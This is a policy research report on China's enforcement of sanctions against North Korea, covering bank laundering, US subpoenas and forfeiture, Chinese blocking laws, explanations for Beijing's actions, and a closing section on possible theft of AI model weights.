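MSMT's second report, *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), covers hacking and IT work. It estimates that 1,000 to 1,500 North Korean IT workers were in China, far more than in any other country. It also finds that North Korea had used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder money from IT work or cryptocurrency theft.

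The banks it names include Bank of China, China Construction Bank and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, all of which had turned North Korean customers away in 2017. North Koreans got round this by using accounts and payment cards in Chinese citizens' names. Chinese brokers held some of the accounts, and North Koreans ran others under Chinese identities.

In 2024, MSMT member governments gave Beijing most of the information about China that MSMT later published, including the identities of North Korean and Chinese nationals. Since 2023, they had also given China details of several cryptocurrency brokers, including photographs, identity documents, bank account numbers and one employer's location. According to MSMT, China "did not indicate that it took any action".

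This is stronger evidence than the silence in Chi's case, because Chinese police had names and account numbers and could have checked a bank account in Shenzhen without foreign help. Still, China may be investigating without telling its rivals, and MSMT's members had an interest in stressing the lack of a response. China might also say that foreign intelligence is not the "verified evidence" that Geng Shuang asked for in 2016, but only Chinese authorities can verify an account at a Chinese bank.

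Cambodia, by comparison, responded to a complaint with a decision that outsiders could see. In late 2024 three MSMT members complained to its government about Huione Pay, a payment company that had handled money for North Korean hackers. The central bank then declined to renew the company's payments licence, but Huione Pay kept operating.

The third report, MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), gives only a rough estimate of the number of North Korean labourers in China, between 20,000 and 70,000. Between 10,000 and 20,000 went home from 2023 to 2025, and about 10,000 new ones arrived between January 2025 and January 2026. MSMT expects the number in China to keep growing.

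China hosts more of these workers than any other country. Worldwide, they earned North Korea between $450 million and $800 million in 2025 (Jung, 2026, *N. Korea's overseas workers generate up to $800m a year*). Even the lower figure is more than four times DHID's $110 million. The North Korean government takes 80% to 90% of the workers' wages.

Beijing cannot plausibly claim ignorance of North Korean workers, as it might of a front company's hidden owners. Ten thousand people cannot enter China in a year, many of them through Dandong, without border officers checking their papers. The UN's deadline for sending such workers home passed in 2019, so the dispute is over UN sanctions rather than American law. The factories that employ them can do so without shell companies or false tracking signals, as long as local officials let the workers stay.

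## What can Washington obtain from China by legal request or by pressure on banks?

When Chinese police do not act on American information, American prosecutors can still seek bank records or money. They can ask the Chinese government for evidence or pressure Chinese banks, which need accounts in the United States to handle dollars. Formal requests have produced very little in North Korean cases. Pressure has given prosecutors a claim on some of the money and made Chinese banks more careful about their customers, but Chinese laws passed since 2018 make it riskier for a bank to cooperate.

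### How a request travels

The United States and China signed a Mutual Legal Assistance Agreement in June 2000. Each promised to help the other in criminal cases, including by supplying documents, as far as its own law permits.

When an American prosecutor wants the statements of an account in Dandong, the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs sends a request to China's Ministry of Justice, which checks that it complies with the two countries' legal assistance agreement and with Chinese law. The ministry then passes it to another authority, such as the police or the state prosecutors, which examines it again before collecting the records from the bank. The records return by the same route and need a certificate before an American court will admit them. Any of these Chinese offices can refuse the request or leave it unanswered.

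The best figures on how often China answers American requests for bank records come from a 2019 court case in Washington. Over about ten years the United States had made roughly 50 such requests, and China had responded to 15. Most of the responses were incomplete, late or uncertified, and some only summarised the records. China's Ministry of Justice told the court that it had sent evidence about financial accounts eight times between 2015 and 2017. Both counts could be right, since the ministry did not say that all eight replies were complete. American officials also acknowledged that some Chinese records had satisfied their investigators.

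DHID was one of the failures. The Justice Department asked China for DHID's bank records in August 2016. According to an FBI agent's sworn statement, Chinese officials nominally agreed at a meeting on 12 August to work with the Americans, and asked for another meeting. About two weeks later they said China would not cooperate. The Americans sent a new request in April 2017. It had gone unanswered for about nine months when Beijing made its statement on the inquiry in January 2018, and there was still no response when the court ruled in March 2019.

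The agent was giving evidence for a government that wanted to show such requests were useless, but the dates are specific and China could have disputed them. They place China's refusal to share evidence before North Korea's September 2016 nuclear test. The Liaoning police announced their own inquiry only after the test, so the American evidence alone had not been enough to win China's cooperation.

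### Three banks refuse to hand over records

In December 2017 prosecutors bypassed the agreement and subpoenaed three Chinese banks for the records of a defunct Hong Kong company, which they believed existed only to obtain dollars for a North Korean state body. The company had moved $105.3 million through the banks' American correspondent accounts, including $57.9 million through a bank with no branch in the United States.

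The court blacked out the banks' names, but press reports identified them as Bank of Communications, China Merchants Bank and Shanghai Pudong Development Bank, according to the lawyer Zagaris (2019). He also connects the case with Mingzheng International Trading, a company the US Treasury sanctioned in 2017. Xie reports in *China Merchants Bank, Bank of Communications and Shanghai Pudong Development Bank dismiss* that all three banks denied breaking sanctions and urged the Americans to use the official channel for cross-border investigations. Prosecutors did not suspect the banks themselves of a crime at that stage.

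In court the banks accepted that the records might help the investigation. They argued that the court had no authority over them, and that even if it did, it should not order a Chinese bank to break Chinese law in China. In January 2018 the bank without an American branch had asked its regulators what to do, and they had told it that the agreement was the only lawful route. In March China's Ministry of Justice promised in writing to handle an American request promptly, and warned the bank that handing records directly to the Americans would bring fines and possibly civil or criminal liability.

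The banks had a good precedent. In 1987 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to punish a state-owned bank for withholding records when producing them would have broken the law of the country where its branch was. The Chinese banks were arguably in a worse position, because they could not escape Chinese law by closing a branch.

Chief Judge Beryl Howell nevertheless ruled against them on 18 March 2019. Two of the banks had accepted the authority of American courts when they opened branches in the United States, and the third had chosen to keep correspondent accounts there. Howell also weighed the two countries' interests. The banks had acted in good faith and the records were in China, which counted in their favour. But the investigation concerned the financing of nuclear weapons, the subpoenas were narrow, and, given China's record of answering requests, she saw little reason to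 expect that the United States could get these documents another way.

Howell also doubted that China would punish the three banks severely, because it owned large stakes in them and they could not name a state-owned company that had suffered severely for obeying a foreign court. In an earlier case she cited, Bank of China froze customers' accounts on an American court's order. The customers sued in Beijing, and the court there made the bank pay only 140 yuan, about $21, in court fees.

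The weakest part of the American case was that prosecutors never sent China a request for these particular records. The ministry, which is usually silent, had explicitly promised a quick answer, but nobody tested that promise. The U.S. government replied that it had heard similar assurances about DHID. It also said that investigators sometimes need records before Chinese authorities have seen them, a concern that a promise of a quick answer does not address.

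On 10 April the court held the banks in contempt and set a fine of $50,000 a day for each (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *In re Grand Jury Investigation of Possible Violations*). It suspended the fines while the banks appealed, and the appeal judges ruled unanimously against them on 30 July. According to the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, the fines were due from 8 August, and none of the banks had yet handed over the records. A year of fines would have cost each bank about $18 million, which a large bank could withstand more easily than the loss of its Chinese licence.

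How the dispute ended is not public. In August 2020 the court posted more than two dozen filings from the case (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020), but their titles do not show whether the banks paid, complied or settled. The ruling therefore established that American courts can order Chinese banks to produce such records, but it is unclear whether the banks will comply.

Prosecutors still valued the precedent. Zia Faruqui, who worked on the case, said that before the Patriot Act of 2001 prosecutors had no way to get records from a foreign bank that had correspondent accounts but no American branch (ACAMS's *US Prosecutors Deploy Extraterritorial Measures Against North Korean Sanctions Evasion*). The law firm Paul, Weiss suggested in *Court Finds that U.S. Investigative Interests Outweigh Violation of Chinese Law* that the subpoenas may also have been part of a wider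 effort to make China answer more requests.

Congress strengthened prosecutors' power to subpoena foreign bank records in January 2021. They can now demand records of any account at a foreign bank that has an American correspondent account, if the records concern a criminal investigation or certain other cases. A conflict with foreign secrecy law is no longer enough by itself to defeat the subpoena.

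### Taking the money instead

Prosecutors who cannot get records may still be able to take money, because American law treats a deposit at a foreign bank as if it were also in that bank's correspondent account in the United States. They first show a judge that money in a Shenyang account, for example, was probably involved in laundering. They then serve a warrant on the American bank that holds the Chinese bank's dollars, and the American bank sets aside an equal amount. Prosecutors do not have to trace the particular dollars.

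The Chinese bank is now short of that money and can try to recover it from its customer. Usually only the customer can contest the seizure, and few such customers would want to appear in an American court. But if the customer has already withdrawn the money, the Chinese bank may be able to claim the seized dollars as its own, so prosecutors have a reason to act before the customer hears about the case.

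This rule put DHID's 25 accounts in China within reach of an American court. In June 2017 prosecutors used the same kind of claim against Mingzheng, seeking about $1.9 million and alleging that the company was a front for the Foreign Trade Bank. If Mingzheng was also the company in the subpoena case, the claim covered less than 2% of the dollars it had moved. Forfeiture can seize money that is in an account or passing through one, but it does little about payments that have already reached a seller.

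The Treasury's action against the Bank of Dandong went further. In June 2017 FinCEN named the bank a "primary money laundering concern" under Section 311, which the Treasury had earlier used against Banco Delta Asia. The final rule, issued in November, barred American banks from keeping correspondent accounts for the Bank of Dandong and required them to guard against it gaining access through another foreign bank's account.

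This rule cut off the whole bank's access to American correspondent accounts, even for customers who had nothing to do with North Korea, whereas a forfeiture claim takes a fixed sum from one customer's dealings. The Treasury did not need a conviction or China's consent to impose it. But the rule did not stop the bank from handling yuan inside China, so a North Korean agent who could do business in yuan could still use the bank.

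### Why did no large bank lose its dollars?

The Bank of Dandong was one of several banks that North Korea's partners used, and not the most important. DHID's network had also used ICBC, and FinCEN had pointed to major Chinese banks in September 2017. If Washington had chosen its target by the number of suspicious accounts, it would more likely have chosen a large bank.

Part of the explanation is legal. A small border bank is easier to describe as a money-laundering concern because suspicious business can make up a large share of its dollar payments, while the same amount would be a tiny fraction of ICBC's. Prosecutors also had little public evidence that senior staff at the large banks knew whom the front companies served, and the subpoenas were partly an attempt to find out.

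Economic cost probably better explains why Washington targeted Dandong's local bank rather than a large Chinese one. Large Chinese banks handle dollar payments for exporters, airlines and oil importers, and for the American companies that trade with them. Cutting one off would delay ordinary payments around the world and invite Chinese retaliation. Dandong's local bank had few such customers, so Washington could use it as a warning.

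The dispute over the subpoenas supports this reading. American law lets the government order US banks to close a foreign bank's correspondent accounts if it ignores a Patriot Act subpoena. In June 2019 a spokeswoman for the prosecutors would not say whether they were considering this penalty, the South China Morning Post reported. Trade talks between the two countries had just collapsed. The bank was still contesting the subpoena in court, which may have protected it at the time. But there is no public sign that the government used the penalty after the bank lost its appeal, and the government appears to have relied on a fine instead.

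Still, the threat probably helped persuade China's largest banks to turn North Koreans away in 2016 and 2017. A bank can refuse to open an account without breaking a secrecy law or admitting anything about the past. Handing over old records is much harder, because they might show that the bank's staff or Chinese officials had tolerated North Korean business. The FBI agent gave a similar reason for China's silence, saying the records could embarrass both the government and the financial industry.

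### What Chinese law now forbids

China has since given its objections to American jurisdiction more legal force. Four measures matter most for a bank or trading company.

| Chinese measure | What a Chinese firm may not do | When the ban applies |
|---|---|---|
| International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law, October 2018 | Give evidence or other assistance to a foreign state for a criminal case | Always, unless the Chinese authorities consent |
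| Blocking rules, January 2021 | Comply with a foreign measure that improperly restricts trade with a third country | After the Ministry of Commerce issues an order |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, June 2021 | Carry out, or help carry out, discriminatory foreign restrictions on Chinese people or firms | Without a separate order |
| Regulations on improper extraterritorial jurisdiction, April 2026 | Carry out, or help carry out, a foreign measure that officials have identified as improper | After officials identify the measure |

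The 2018 law affects subpoenas most directly. It took effect while the three banks were resisting theirs, but it mostly made an existing position law, since Chinese regulators had given the same instruction nine months earlier. It also bars foreign investigators from gathering evidence in China without permission. Without that permission, an FBI agent could not lawfully interview a DHID bookkeeper in Dandong, and the bookkeeper could not lawfully volunteer the company's ledgers. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires similar approval before anyone gives data stored in China to a foreign court or police force.

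The 2021 blocking rules concern trade rather than evidence. They cover foreign measures that stop Chinese parties from dealing normally with people in third countries, as the law firm Paul Hastings explains in *China expands legal toolkit to counter foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction*. North Korea counts as a third country, so the ministry could in principle forbid a Chinese bank from refusing North Korean business on account of American sanctions. Until it issues such an order, the rules allow the bank to comply with the sanctions.

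China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law can apply when the sanctioned party is Chinese. If the US Treasury lists a Dandong coal trader and a Chinese bank closes the trader's account for that reason alone, the trader could sue the bank in a Chinese court. The bank would be safer if it cited its own commercial reasons or a UN resolution.

The State Council's April 2026 regulations (Decree 835) are its first to deal specifically with such foreign measures, according to Morrison Foerster's *China Issues New Regulations Countering Foreign States’ Extraterritorial Restrictive Measures*. They mostly organise and extend tools that China has built up since 2020 (Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026)). One extension is that they cover foreign enforcement actions as well as laws, according to White & Case's *China issues new countering improper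 extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations*, so officials could declare a particular subpoena or seizure order improper.

Officials have wide discretion in making that decision. According to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*, they consider whether the conduct has an appropriate connection with the foreign country, whether the measure harms Chinese interests, and any other factor they think relevant. They can then order a named firm not to comply. A firm that disobeys risks fines, limits on its trade and data transfers, and restrictions on leaving the country. Anyone whose rights suffer because a firm helped carry out the foreign measure can sue for compensation.

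Under the regulations, China may also place a foreign organisation that promotes or takes part in such a measure on a "Malicious Entity List", freeze its property in China and forbid Chinese firms to deal with it. Chinese law cannot stop an American bank from obeying a seizure warrant in New York, but it could expose the bank to penalties in China for doing so. It might also prevent the Chinese bank from recovering the seized sum from its customer, if officials decided that recovering the money would help carry out the American order.

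China soon showed that it would use these powers. On 2 May 2026 the Ministry of Commerce forbade Chinese parties to recognise, enforce or comply with American sanctions on five Chinese refiners accused of trading in Iranian oil. Reed Smith describes this as a blocking order based mainly on the 2021 rules and earlier laws. The ministry had been slow to use those rules, which it had issued more than five years earlier, and it acted for large industrial companies in a trade that matters to China's energy supply.

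A similar order for a company like DHID would be harder to justify. The ministry objected to sanctions that lack UN authorisation, and said that its order did not affect China's international obligations. Those obligations include the UN sanctions on North Korea that China voted for. A Chinese bank that refuses to serve KKBC today is carrying out a UN resolution, but a bank that refuses to serve a Chinese coal trader listed only by the Treasury has no such protection. Many of the facilitators that Washington has accused are listed only by the Treasury.

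### Could American officials repeat the 2016 approach?

These Chinese laws allow a private approach like the one American officials made before they unsealed the DHID charges. A foreign government may hand over a file, and Chinese police may then open a case under Chinese law. The laws favour this arrangement because it leaves the decision with Chinese authorities. The governments that passed names and account numbers to Beijing in 2023 and 2024 took much the same approach and reported no sign of action. Since the laws allowed Beijing to respond, the more likely obstacle was its lack of interest in doing so.

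American investigators could also build much of a similar case without Chinese help. In the DHID case they had the company's emails and the American banks' payment records. They lacked records of payments inside China, which the 2018 law has made harder to get from anyone but the Chinese government. An approach to Beijing today might lead to a Chinese inquiry, as it may have done in 2016, but Washington would probably not get the evidence.

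The greatest change from 2016 would come after the private meeting. China responded to the American charges that September with a protest from its Foreign Ministry. It could now order its banks to ignore the sanctions and penalise those that obeyed. American officials who wanted Chinese police to act might have to delay or narrow their own sanctions, or base the case on a breach of UN resolutions rather than American law. But if they delay, a suspect who learns of the approach can empty the accounts before prosecutors reach the money.

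## What explains when Beijing acts?

Chinese police can lawfully open a case on foreign evidence, but they rarely seem to want to in North Korean cases. Analysts have offered several explanations for the exceptions, and nearly all of them fit DHID, because a UN resolution, American evidence, a nuclear test and a political scandal in Liaoning all came within seven months. The order of events in 2016 helps distinguish between the explanations, as do cases where one or more of these factors was missing.

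### The rival explanations

Cheng Xiaohe, a North Korea specialist at Renmin University, emphasized the role of American evidence in prompting Beijing to act. "If the United States makes concrete allegations, China has to oblige," he said in a September 2016 New York Times report, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. He thought Beijing might focus on one relatively small company as a warning to bigger businesses, such as banks.

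*Risky Business* (Thompson, 2017), C4ADS's follow-up to its first study of DHID, suggests why Beijing would worry about banks. Closing DHID removed a company that had exposed Chinese banks to "significant reputational and material risk". According to the law firm Davis Polk (2018), US Treasury Under Secretary Sigal Mandelker later urged Beijing to expel North Korea's financial agents and suggested that Chinese banks could become targets if it did not.

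Others emphasise anger at Pyongyang. RAND's *China's Reluctance on Sanctions Enforcement in North Korea* (2018) credits "China's anger with Kim" for an unprecedented year of cooperation, in which Beijing voted for three rounds of UN sanctions. Su and Saalman's *China's Engagement of North Korea* (2017), which draws on consultations with more than 25 experts, most of them in China, dates the change in Beijing's attitude to North Korea's nuclear test of February 2013, during a handover of power in China.

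Another explanation is the state of China's relations with the United States. Balbina Hwang, a visiting professor quoted by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argued that Beijing backed the March 2016 sanctions mainly to ease tensions with Washington over the South China Sea and cyber espionage. Relations soon worsened. In July 2016 Washington and Seoul decided to deploy THAAD, an American missile defence system, in South Korea. China objected that the system's radar could reach far into Chinese territory. Su and Saalman list THAAD among the reasons China became less willing to work with the United States on North Korea.

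NK News' *How China's Hongxiang crackdown hurts N. Korea and helps sanctions efforts* explains the case as part of Xi Jinping's domestic anti-corruption drive. Beijing says it was carrying out a UN resolution.

Fear of North Korea's collapse and the interests of local officials mostly explain why China holds back. Kong argues in *Support from China* (2022) that Beijing will give North Korea enough economic support to survive if collapse threatens. Beijing also worries about losing influence. Scholars with government ties fear that Pyongyang could realign with Washington, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China North Korea Strategic Rift* (2022). Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Jun predicted lukewarm enforcement for similar reasons in *Getting China to Enforce Sanctions on North Korea* (2013), even though China's incentives to enforce had grown.

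People in Dandong have a more personal stake in the trade. A 2016 column in The Korea Times estimated that cross-border trade supported 20% to 30% of the city's livelihoods in some way. John Park, a Harvard researcher whom Thompson quotes, says that the heads of private trading companies buy the services of local police and well-connected officials, who soon become full partners.

Several of these motives can operate at once because different officials hold them. The Asan Forum's *China's Interests, Actors, and the Implementation of Sanctions against North Korea* distinguishes diplomats in New York, who want China to look responsible, from ministries in Beijing and from border officials concerned with trade and migrants. China's votes at the UN are therefore a poor predictor of what a customs officer in Dandong will do.

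### What changed between June and September 2016?

DHID received its oil import licence in June 2016, after North Korea's nuclear test in January and China's vote for Resolution 2270 in March. So neither the test nor a binding UN resolution was enough to turn the authorities against the company.

Between June and the police notice in September, American officials presented their evidence, Obama pressed Xi on sanctions, North Korea tested another bomb and Ma Xiaohong lost her seat in the provincial congress over a scandal. The American evidence gave the police a specific allegation against a specific company, which the test and the scandal did not, though China still refused to share DHID's bank records. Cheng's explanation fits this sequence best if "oblige" means opening an inquiry and not necessarily finishing one. The unnamed American official agreed with him, saying the visits to Beijing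 had compelled the inquiry, but had an interest in taking the credit.

The threat to Chinese banks is a plausible motive for the inquiry, but there is no direct evidence for it. Several Chinese banks held DHID's accounts, and Congress had passed a law that year to push Beijing into penalising companies like DHID. No Chinese official is known to have mentioned the banks as a reason for the inquiry.

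The THAAD dispute seems to explain little about the DHID inquiry, since it could have pushed enforcement either way. It should have made an inquiry less likely, and border checks do seem to have relaxed after July. Lee Jong-seok, a former South Korean unification minister, visited the border in August and heard from local people that Chinese customs had become much easier to get through. China's imports of North Korean coal that month were 74% higher than a year before and set a monthly record, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. But the police announced their inquiry within weeks, and in November China accepted the first UN limits on the value and volume of North Korean coal exports. The commission also reports a theory that China might enforce sanctions more strictly to show that South Korea did not need THAAD.

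Ma may have lost her protection because of the vote-buying scandal, but the scandal does not explain why police chose a company that traded with North Korea. Ten years earlier, she had told a Chinese newspaper how much she depended on politics: "If the political winds really change, our business will be smashed to smithereens."

Beijing had little reason to fear that closing DHID would destabilise North Korea. The company's average annual trade equalled only about 2% of the $5.4 billion the two countries traded in 2015, and other traders could buy the same coal. Local officials had more to lose than Beijing did. Dandong's government had supported Ma, so it may be significant that the provincial police announced the inquiry, but they might have handled such a large case anyway.

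### The cases side by side

The table compares DHID with the other cases. The ratings are judgements about the situation at the time, and "none known" means there is no public record of a response.

| Case | Public evidence | UN legal basis | Bank exposure | Recent provocation | Target's size and protection | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banco Delta Asia, 2005–07 | US Treasury accusation | None at first | High | No nuclear test yet | Small bank in Macau | Macau froze about $25 million, then agreed to release it |
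| Missile launchers, 2011–13 | Parade footage, UN findings | Strong | None known | Third test, before the UN findings | State-owned company | Explanation to the UN, no known penalty |
| Foreign Trade Bank account, 2013 | US sanctions listing | Partial | High | Third test | North Korea's main foreign-exchange bank | Bank of China closed the account |
| KKBC's Dandong office, 2016 | UN listing, business listings | Strong | Unclear | Fourth and fifth tests | Local office of a North Korean bank | Reported inquiry, no known result |
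| DHID, 2016 | US file, then court papers | Partial | High | Fifth test | Large border trader losing protection | Police inquiry, frozen shares, no known verdict |
| North Korean bank customers, 2016–17 | US warnings to banks | Partial | High | Fifth test; many limits came before the sixth | Mostly ordinary customers | Banks refused or restricted accounts |
| Bank of Dandong, 2017 | US Treasury findings | Partial | High | Fifth test, nine months earlier | Small local bank | None known |
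| Dandong Zhicheng, 2017 | US court papers | Weak | Some | Sixth test, within weeks | Top importer from North Korea | None known |
| Trade bans and company closures, 2017–18 | Customs data, company registers | Strong | Low | Sixth test | Whole industries | Imports fell 87.7% in 2018; at least one firm lost its licence |
| Three banks' records, 2017–19 | US court filings | Unclear | High | Sixth test | Large banks, partly state-owned | Officials forbade direct disclosure |
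| North Korean workers, since 2019 | Visible workforce | Strong | Low | Last test two years before the deadline | Factories and local employers | Many stayed, some expelled |
| Foreign Trade Bank fronts, 2020 | US indictment | Strong for branches | Some | No nuclear test since 2017 | Hidden branches and small firms | None known |
| Fuel tankers, 2020 | Satellite images | Strong | Low | No nuclear test since 2017 | Shipowners, protection unknown | Disputed the total; said one investigation was incomplete |
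| Cryptocurrency brokers, 2023–24 | Names and account numbers, given privately | Partial | Some | No nuclear test since 2017 | Individual brokers | No reported action |

Chinese ministries issued their broadest orders, the trade bans and company closures of 2017, to carry out UN resolutions. But UN rules also covered the missile launchers, the fuel deliveries and the workers, and in those cases China did much less. UN resolutions therefore help explain China's general orders, but not which violators the authorities pursue.

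Nuclear tests also haven't consistently led Beijing to act. DHID acquired its first front companies about three months after North Korea's second test (May 2009) and offered its largest known urea deal less than a month after the third (February 2013). Chinese police are not known to have acted either time. The effect of a test may also wear off. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found that China has tended to enforce new sanctions strictly for a few months and then relax.

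The political scientist Inhan Kim argues that China's enforcement of sanctions depends on both its own need to discipline Pyongyang and pressure from Washington. In Kim's view, both were too weak to produce meaningful enforcement until the Trump administration took office in 2017. The DHID inquiry began under Obama, so it is an exception unless it was only for show, which it may have been, since no verdict is known. Both causes grew stronger in 2017, so that year's trade bans are not evidence for one over the other. The timing of the banks' restrictions, however, points towards American pressure.

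The risk of losing access to dollars has the most consistent effect, but only on banks. Banks or their regulators cut off North Korean customers in 2005, 2013 and 2016–17, each time when that access was at risk. The same risk did not make three large banks hand over records while their case was before the American courts, nor did it lead to any known Chinese penalty for the Bank of Dandong. That bank had put $786 million through American banks in the three years to May 2015, including payments linked to North Korean entities under UN sanctions, according to FDD (2017).

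Relations between China and the United States seem to affect China's conduct at the UN more than they affect its published trade bans. Niu found that experts' objections in the UN Panel's reports peaked in a report written between February and August 2021, when Beijing and Washington were quarrelling and China's relations with North Korea were improving. Yet China's bans on North Korean exports stayed in force through the trade war that began in 2018.

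China has been more flexible about what it supplies. Its exports to North Korea fell by only about a third in 2018, far less than its imports. That is consistent with Beijing fearing North Korea's collapse, although the UN bans also targeted North Korea's exports most heavily. Stimson Center's *China's Sanctions Enforcement and Fuel Prices in North Korea* similarly finds that Beijing adjusted fuel supplies according to its security priorities, partly to spare North Korea severe hardship.

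Those priorities have since shifted further towards Pyongyang. *Xi Jinping in Pyongyang* (2026), an analysis by the Polish think tank PISM, says that Xi did not mention the nuclear issue when he visited North Korea in June 2026, and that China enforces UN sanctions selectively in order to weaken them. The Lowy Institute's *Why China now embraces nuclear North Korea* says that Beijing now handles the relationship as a matter of national security, with a former security official in charge of ties between the two ruling parties. If anger at North Korea's nuclear weapons once encouraged Beijing to enforce sanctions, it probably does so less now.

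Dandong Zhicheng, the company most like DHID, is the hardest case for most of these explanations. It imported more than DHID, accounting for 9.19% of North Korean exports to China in 2016, according to Thompson. North Korea tested a bomb within weeks of the American action, when Washington was applying heavy pressure. Yet Chinese police are not known to have opened an inquiry.

Cheng's idea that the DHID case was a warning could explain the difference, because police who had already made an example of one company had less need to do so again. The owner of Dandong Zhicheng may also have had better protection than Ma, or American officials may not have approached Beijing privately first. But a private approach is not enough by itself, since American officials made one about the cryptocurrency brokers and no action against them was reported.

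### Could China police this trade?

Chinese officials could argue that they cannot watch every trader on a long border, and some evidence supports that claim. The Asan Forum notes that most firms in the trade have fewer than 100 employees and that Beijing controls companies and provinces less firmly than foreigners assume. It also found no sign that China had passed the national laws needed to apply the sanctions consistently.

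Thompson found only 5,233 Chinese companies in the records of trade with North Korea from 2013 to 2016. By comparison, 67,163 Chinese companies exported to South Korea in 2016 alone. Fifty inspectors who each reviewed two companies a week could check all 5,233 in about a year.

Trade was also concentrated in a few companies. The ten largest importers handled almost 30% of China's purchases from North Korea in 2016. Seven leading firms linked to the owners or managers of one Dandong company supplied 5.6% of China's exports to North Korea over the four years. Thompson does not accuse all these firms of breaking the law, but inspectors could have started with them. Some companies also belonged to the same group, so there were fewer separate businesses than companies. The Hongxiang group had 18 companies in China.

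The Peterson Institute for International Economics checked the data behind the figure of 5,233 companies for C4ADS and found only the discrepancies usual in trade statistics. But such records leave out smugglers, tankers that deliver fuel secretly and brokers who move only money. They also don't show whose dollars pay for the fertiliser a company sells to North Korea. The figure is therefore good evidence that China could supervise declared trade, but weak evidence that it could find every hidden payment.

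Officials could have found some of the companies mentioned in UN Panel reports without searching for them. These companies took part in the October 2014 trade fair in Dandong, one of a series that local government offices largely organised, according to the Asan Forum.

In 2014 the Panel also named Fan Mintian, a Chinese shipping operator, as an owner of a firm that had reportedly run a ship suspected of carrying missile parts to Myanmar. Two years later Egypt seized another ship, the *Jie Shun*, with 30,000 North Korean rocket-propelled grenades under its cargo of iron ore. Fan held the ship's compliance certificate, according to the Panel's 2017 report, which Thompson cites. Fan may not have known about the weapons, but because the Panel had named him in 2014, Chinese police could have questioned him then without searching thousands of companies.

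Beijing seems to have been able to control the border when it wanted to. The government reassigned many local officials who had ignored shady deals, according to the Lowy Institute's *Sanction busting North Korea style*. It also warned smugglers that it would no longer tolerate "good smuggling", meaning anything except weapons and drugs, and smuggling networks stopped working. If this account is right, officials had known about much of the smuggling and allowed it.

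Some critics conclude that the violations are deliberate. Aaron Arnold, a former member of the UN Panel, said the links between China and sanctions evasion were so extensive that it was "very hard to say it's not intentional", according to RUSI's *China Backed Nuclear Sanctions on North Korea* (2023). Chang's *China's Violation of Sanctions Vis-à-Vis North Korea* (2025) attributes the violations to China's top-down communist system. This explanation is too simple for Dandong, where local officials had their own reasons to ignore Beijing's orders. It is more persuasive for the workers, whom border officers must admit to the country, and for China's conduct at the UN.

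### Beijing's own account

China says it enforces UN measures but has no obligation to enforce American ones. In the week before the American charges, its Foreign Ministry said that Hongxiang was under investigation in line with Resolution 2270, according to Toh. Unlike the police notice, this statement presented the inquiry as UN enforcement.

This position is consistent with China's own conduct, as Niu found no public record of it ever imposing formal unilateral sanctions on North Korea. It also fits the lack of action against Dandong Zhicheng, where the UN legal basis was weak. Some scholars share part of Beijing's view. Lee and Kim (2022), in *From a willing good cop to a reluctant bad cop*, blame the UN's failure to contain North Korea's nuclear ambitions more on the United States' development of its own sanctions than on Chinese non-compliance.

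Beijing also regards sanctions as a way to bring about talks. In May 2025, Geng Shuang, who was the Foreign Ministry spokesman in 2016 and had become China's deputy representative to the UN, told the Security Council that sanctions are "a means, not an end", The Asia Business Daily reported. An official who thinks this way might reasonably relax enforcement when negotiations look promising, although individual governments may not make that choice under the resolutions.

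The account does not explain cases where the UN rules are clear and China still did little, as with the workers. China has also helped to decide what those rules cover. China and Russia insisted on major exemptions in the 2016 resolution, including an undefined exemption for "livelihood" coal sales. Arms Control Association's *From Paper to Practice* concluded that China probably wanted leverage over North Korea and would vary its enforcement. In 2015 China told the sanctions committee that it would not support listing people or companies close to the North Korean government, according to the Asan Forum. Beijing can therefore keep a target off the UN list and then point out that only the United States has listed it.

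### How much can these cases prove?

Fourteen cases are too few to separate the effects of seven possible causes, especially as half the cases began in 2016 or 2017, when nuclear tests, UN votes and American pressure all increased together. The responses also differ in kind, from banks closing accounts to protect their business to police using state power to detain a company's founder.

The sample is also biased, because most of these cases are public only because American officials or UN investigators published them. If Chinese police quietly closed ten trading companies in 2015 without American prompting, none would appear in the table, and foreign evidence would look more important than it was.

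Secrecy also makes it easy to overstate what China did. In November 2016, Cho wrote in *A Work Order for Sanctions Repair* that Chinese authorities had charged Ma with exporting goods banned by the UN, but no such charge is publicly known. Cathcart warns in *Evaded States* (2018) that both governments withhold information about the border and that many press stories rest on a single unconfirmed source. A court judgment against Ma, or proof that police had released her without charge, would considerably change the assessment of the DHID case.

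### Conditions that make Chinese action more likely

- A UN resolution covers the conduct. The record supports this well for general orders to ministries and companies, but poorly for action against individual violators.
- Chinese banks risk losing access to dollars. This is well supported as a reason for banks to drop customers, but weakly supported as a reason for police to open a case.
- North Korea has recently tested a nuclear weapon. Support is moderate, since major measures followed the tests of 2013, 2016 and 2017, but DHID kept working with KKBC after two earlier tests.
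- American officials have privately given Beijing specific evidence. Support is moderate for DHID and weak overall, because similar information about cryptocurrency brokers brought no visible response.
- The target has lost political protection, and North Korea can do without it. DHID fits this condition, but support is weak because little is known about who protected the others.
- China and the United States are on good terms. Support is weak, since police opened the DHID inquiry during the THAAD dispute and the trade bans outlasted the start of the trade war.

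## If North Korea stole model weights, what could Chinese authorities find, seize or prosecute?

DHID needed ships to move fertiliser and banks to move dollars, so other companies held records of its business. A thief could copy the weights of an advanced AI model without ships or banks. There is no well-supported public report that North Korea has stolen such weights or tried to.

### What North Korean hackers have done so far

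The allegation closest to weight theft comes from CraftedSignal (2026), an unsigned threat brief. It says that Lazarus, North Korea's best-known hacking group, scouts AI model providers as well as cryptocurrency exchanges, and uses contractors' systems, fake job candidates and tampered software to get in. According to the brief, the group wants to work faster so that it can steal more cryptocurrency. Access to a good model would serve that aim even without the weights. Nobody has confirmed the brief's account.

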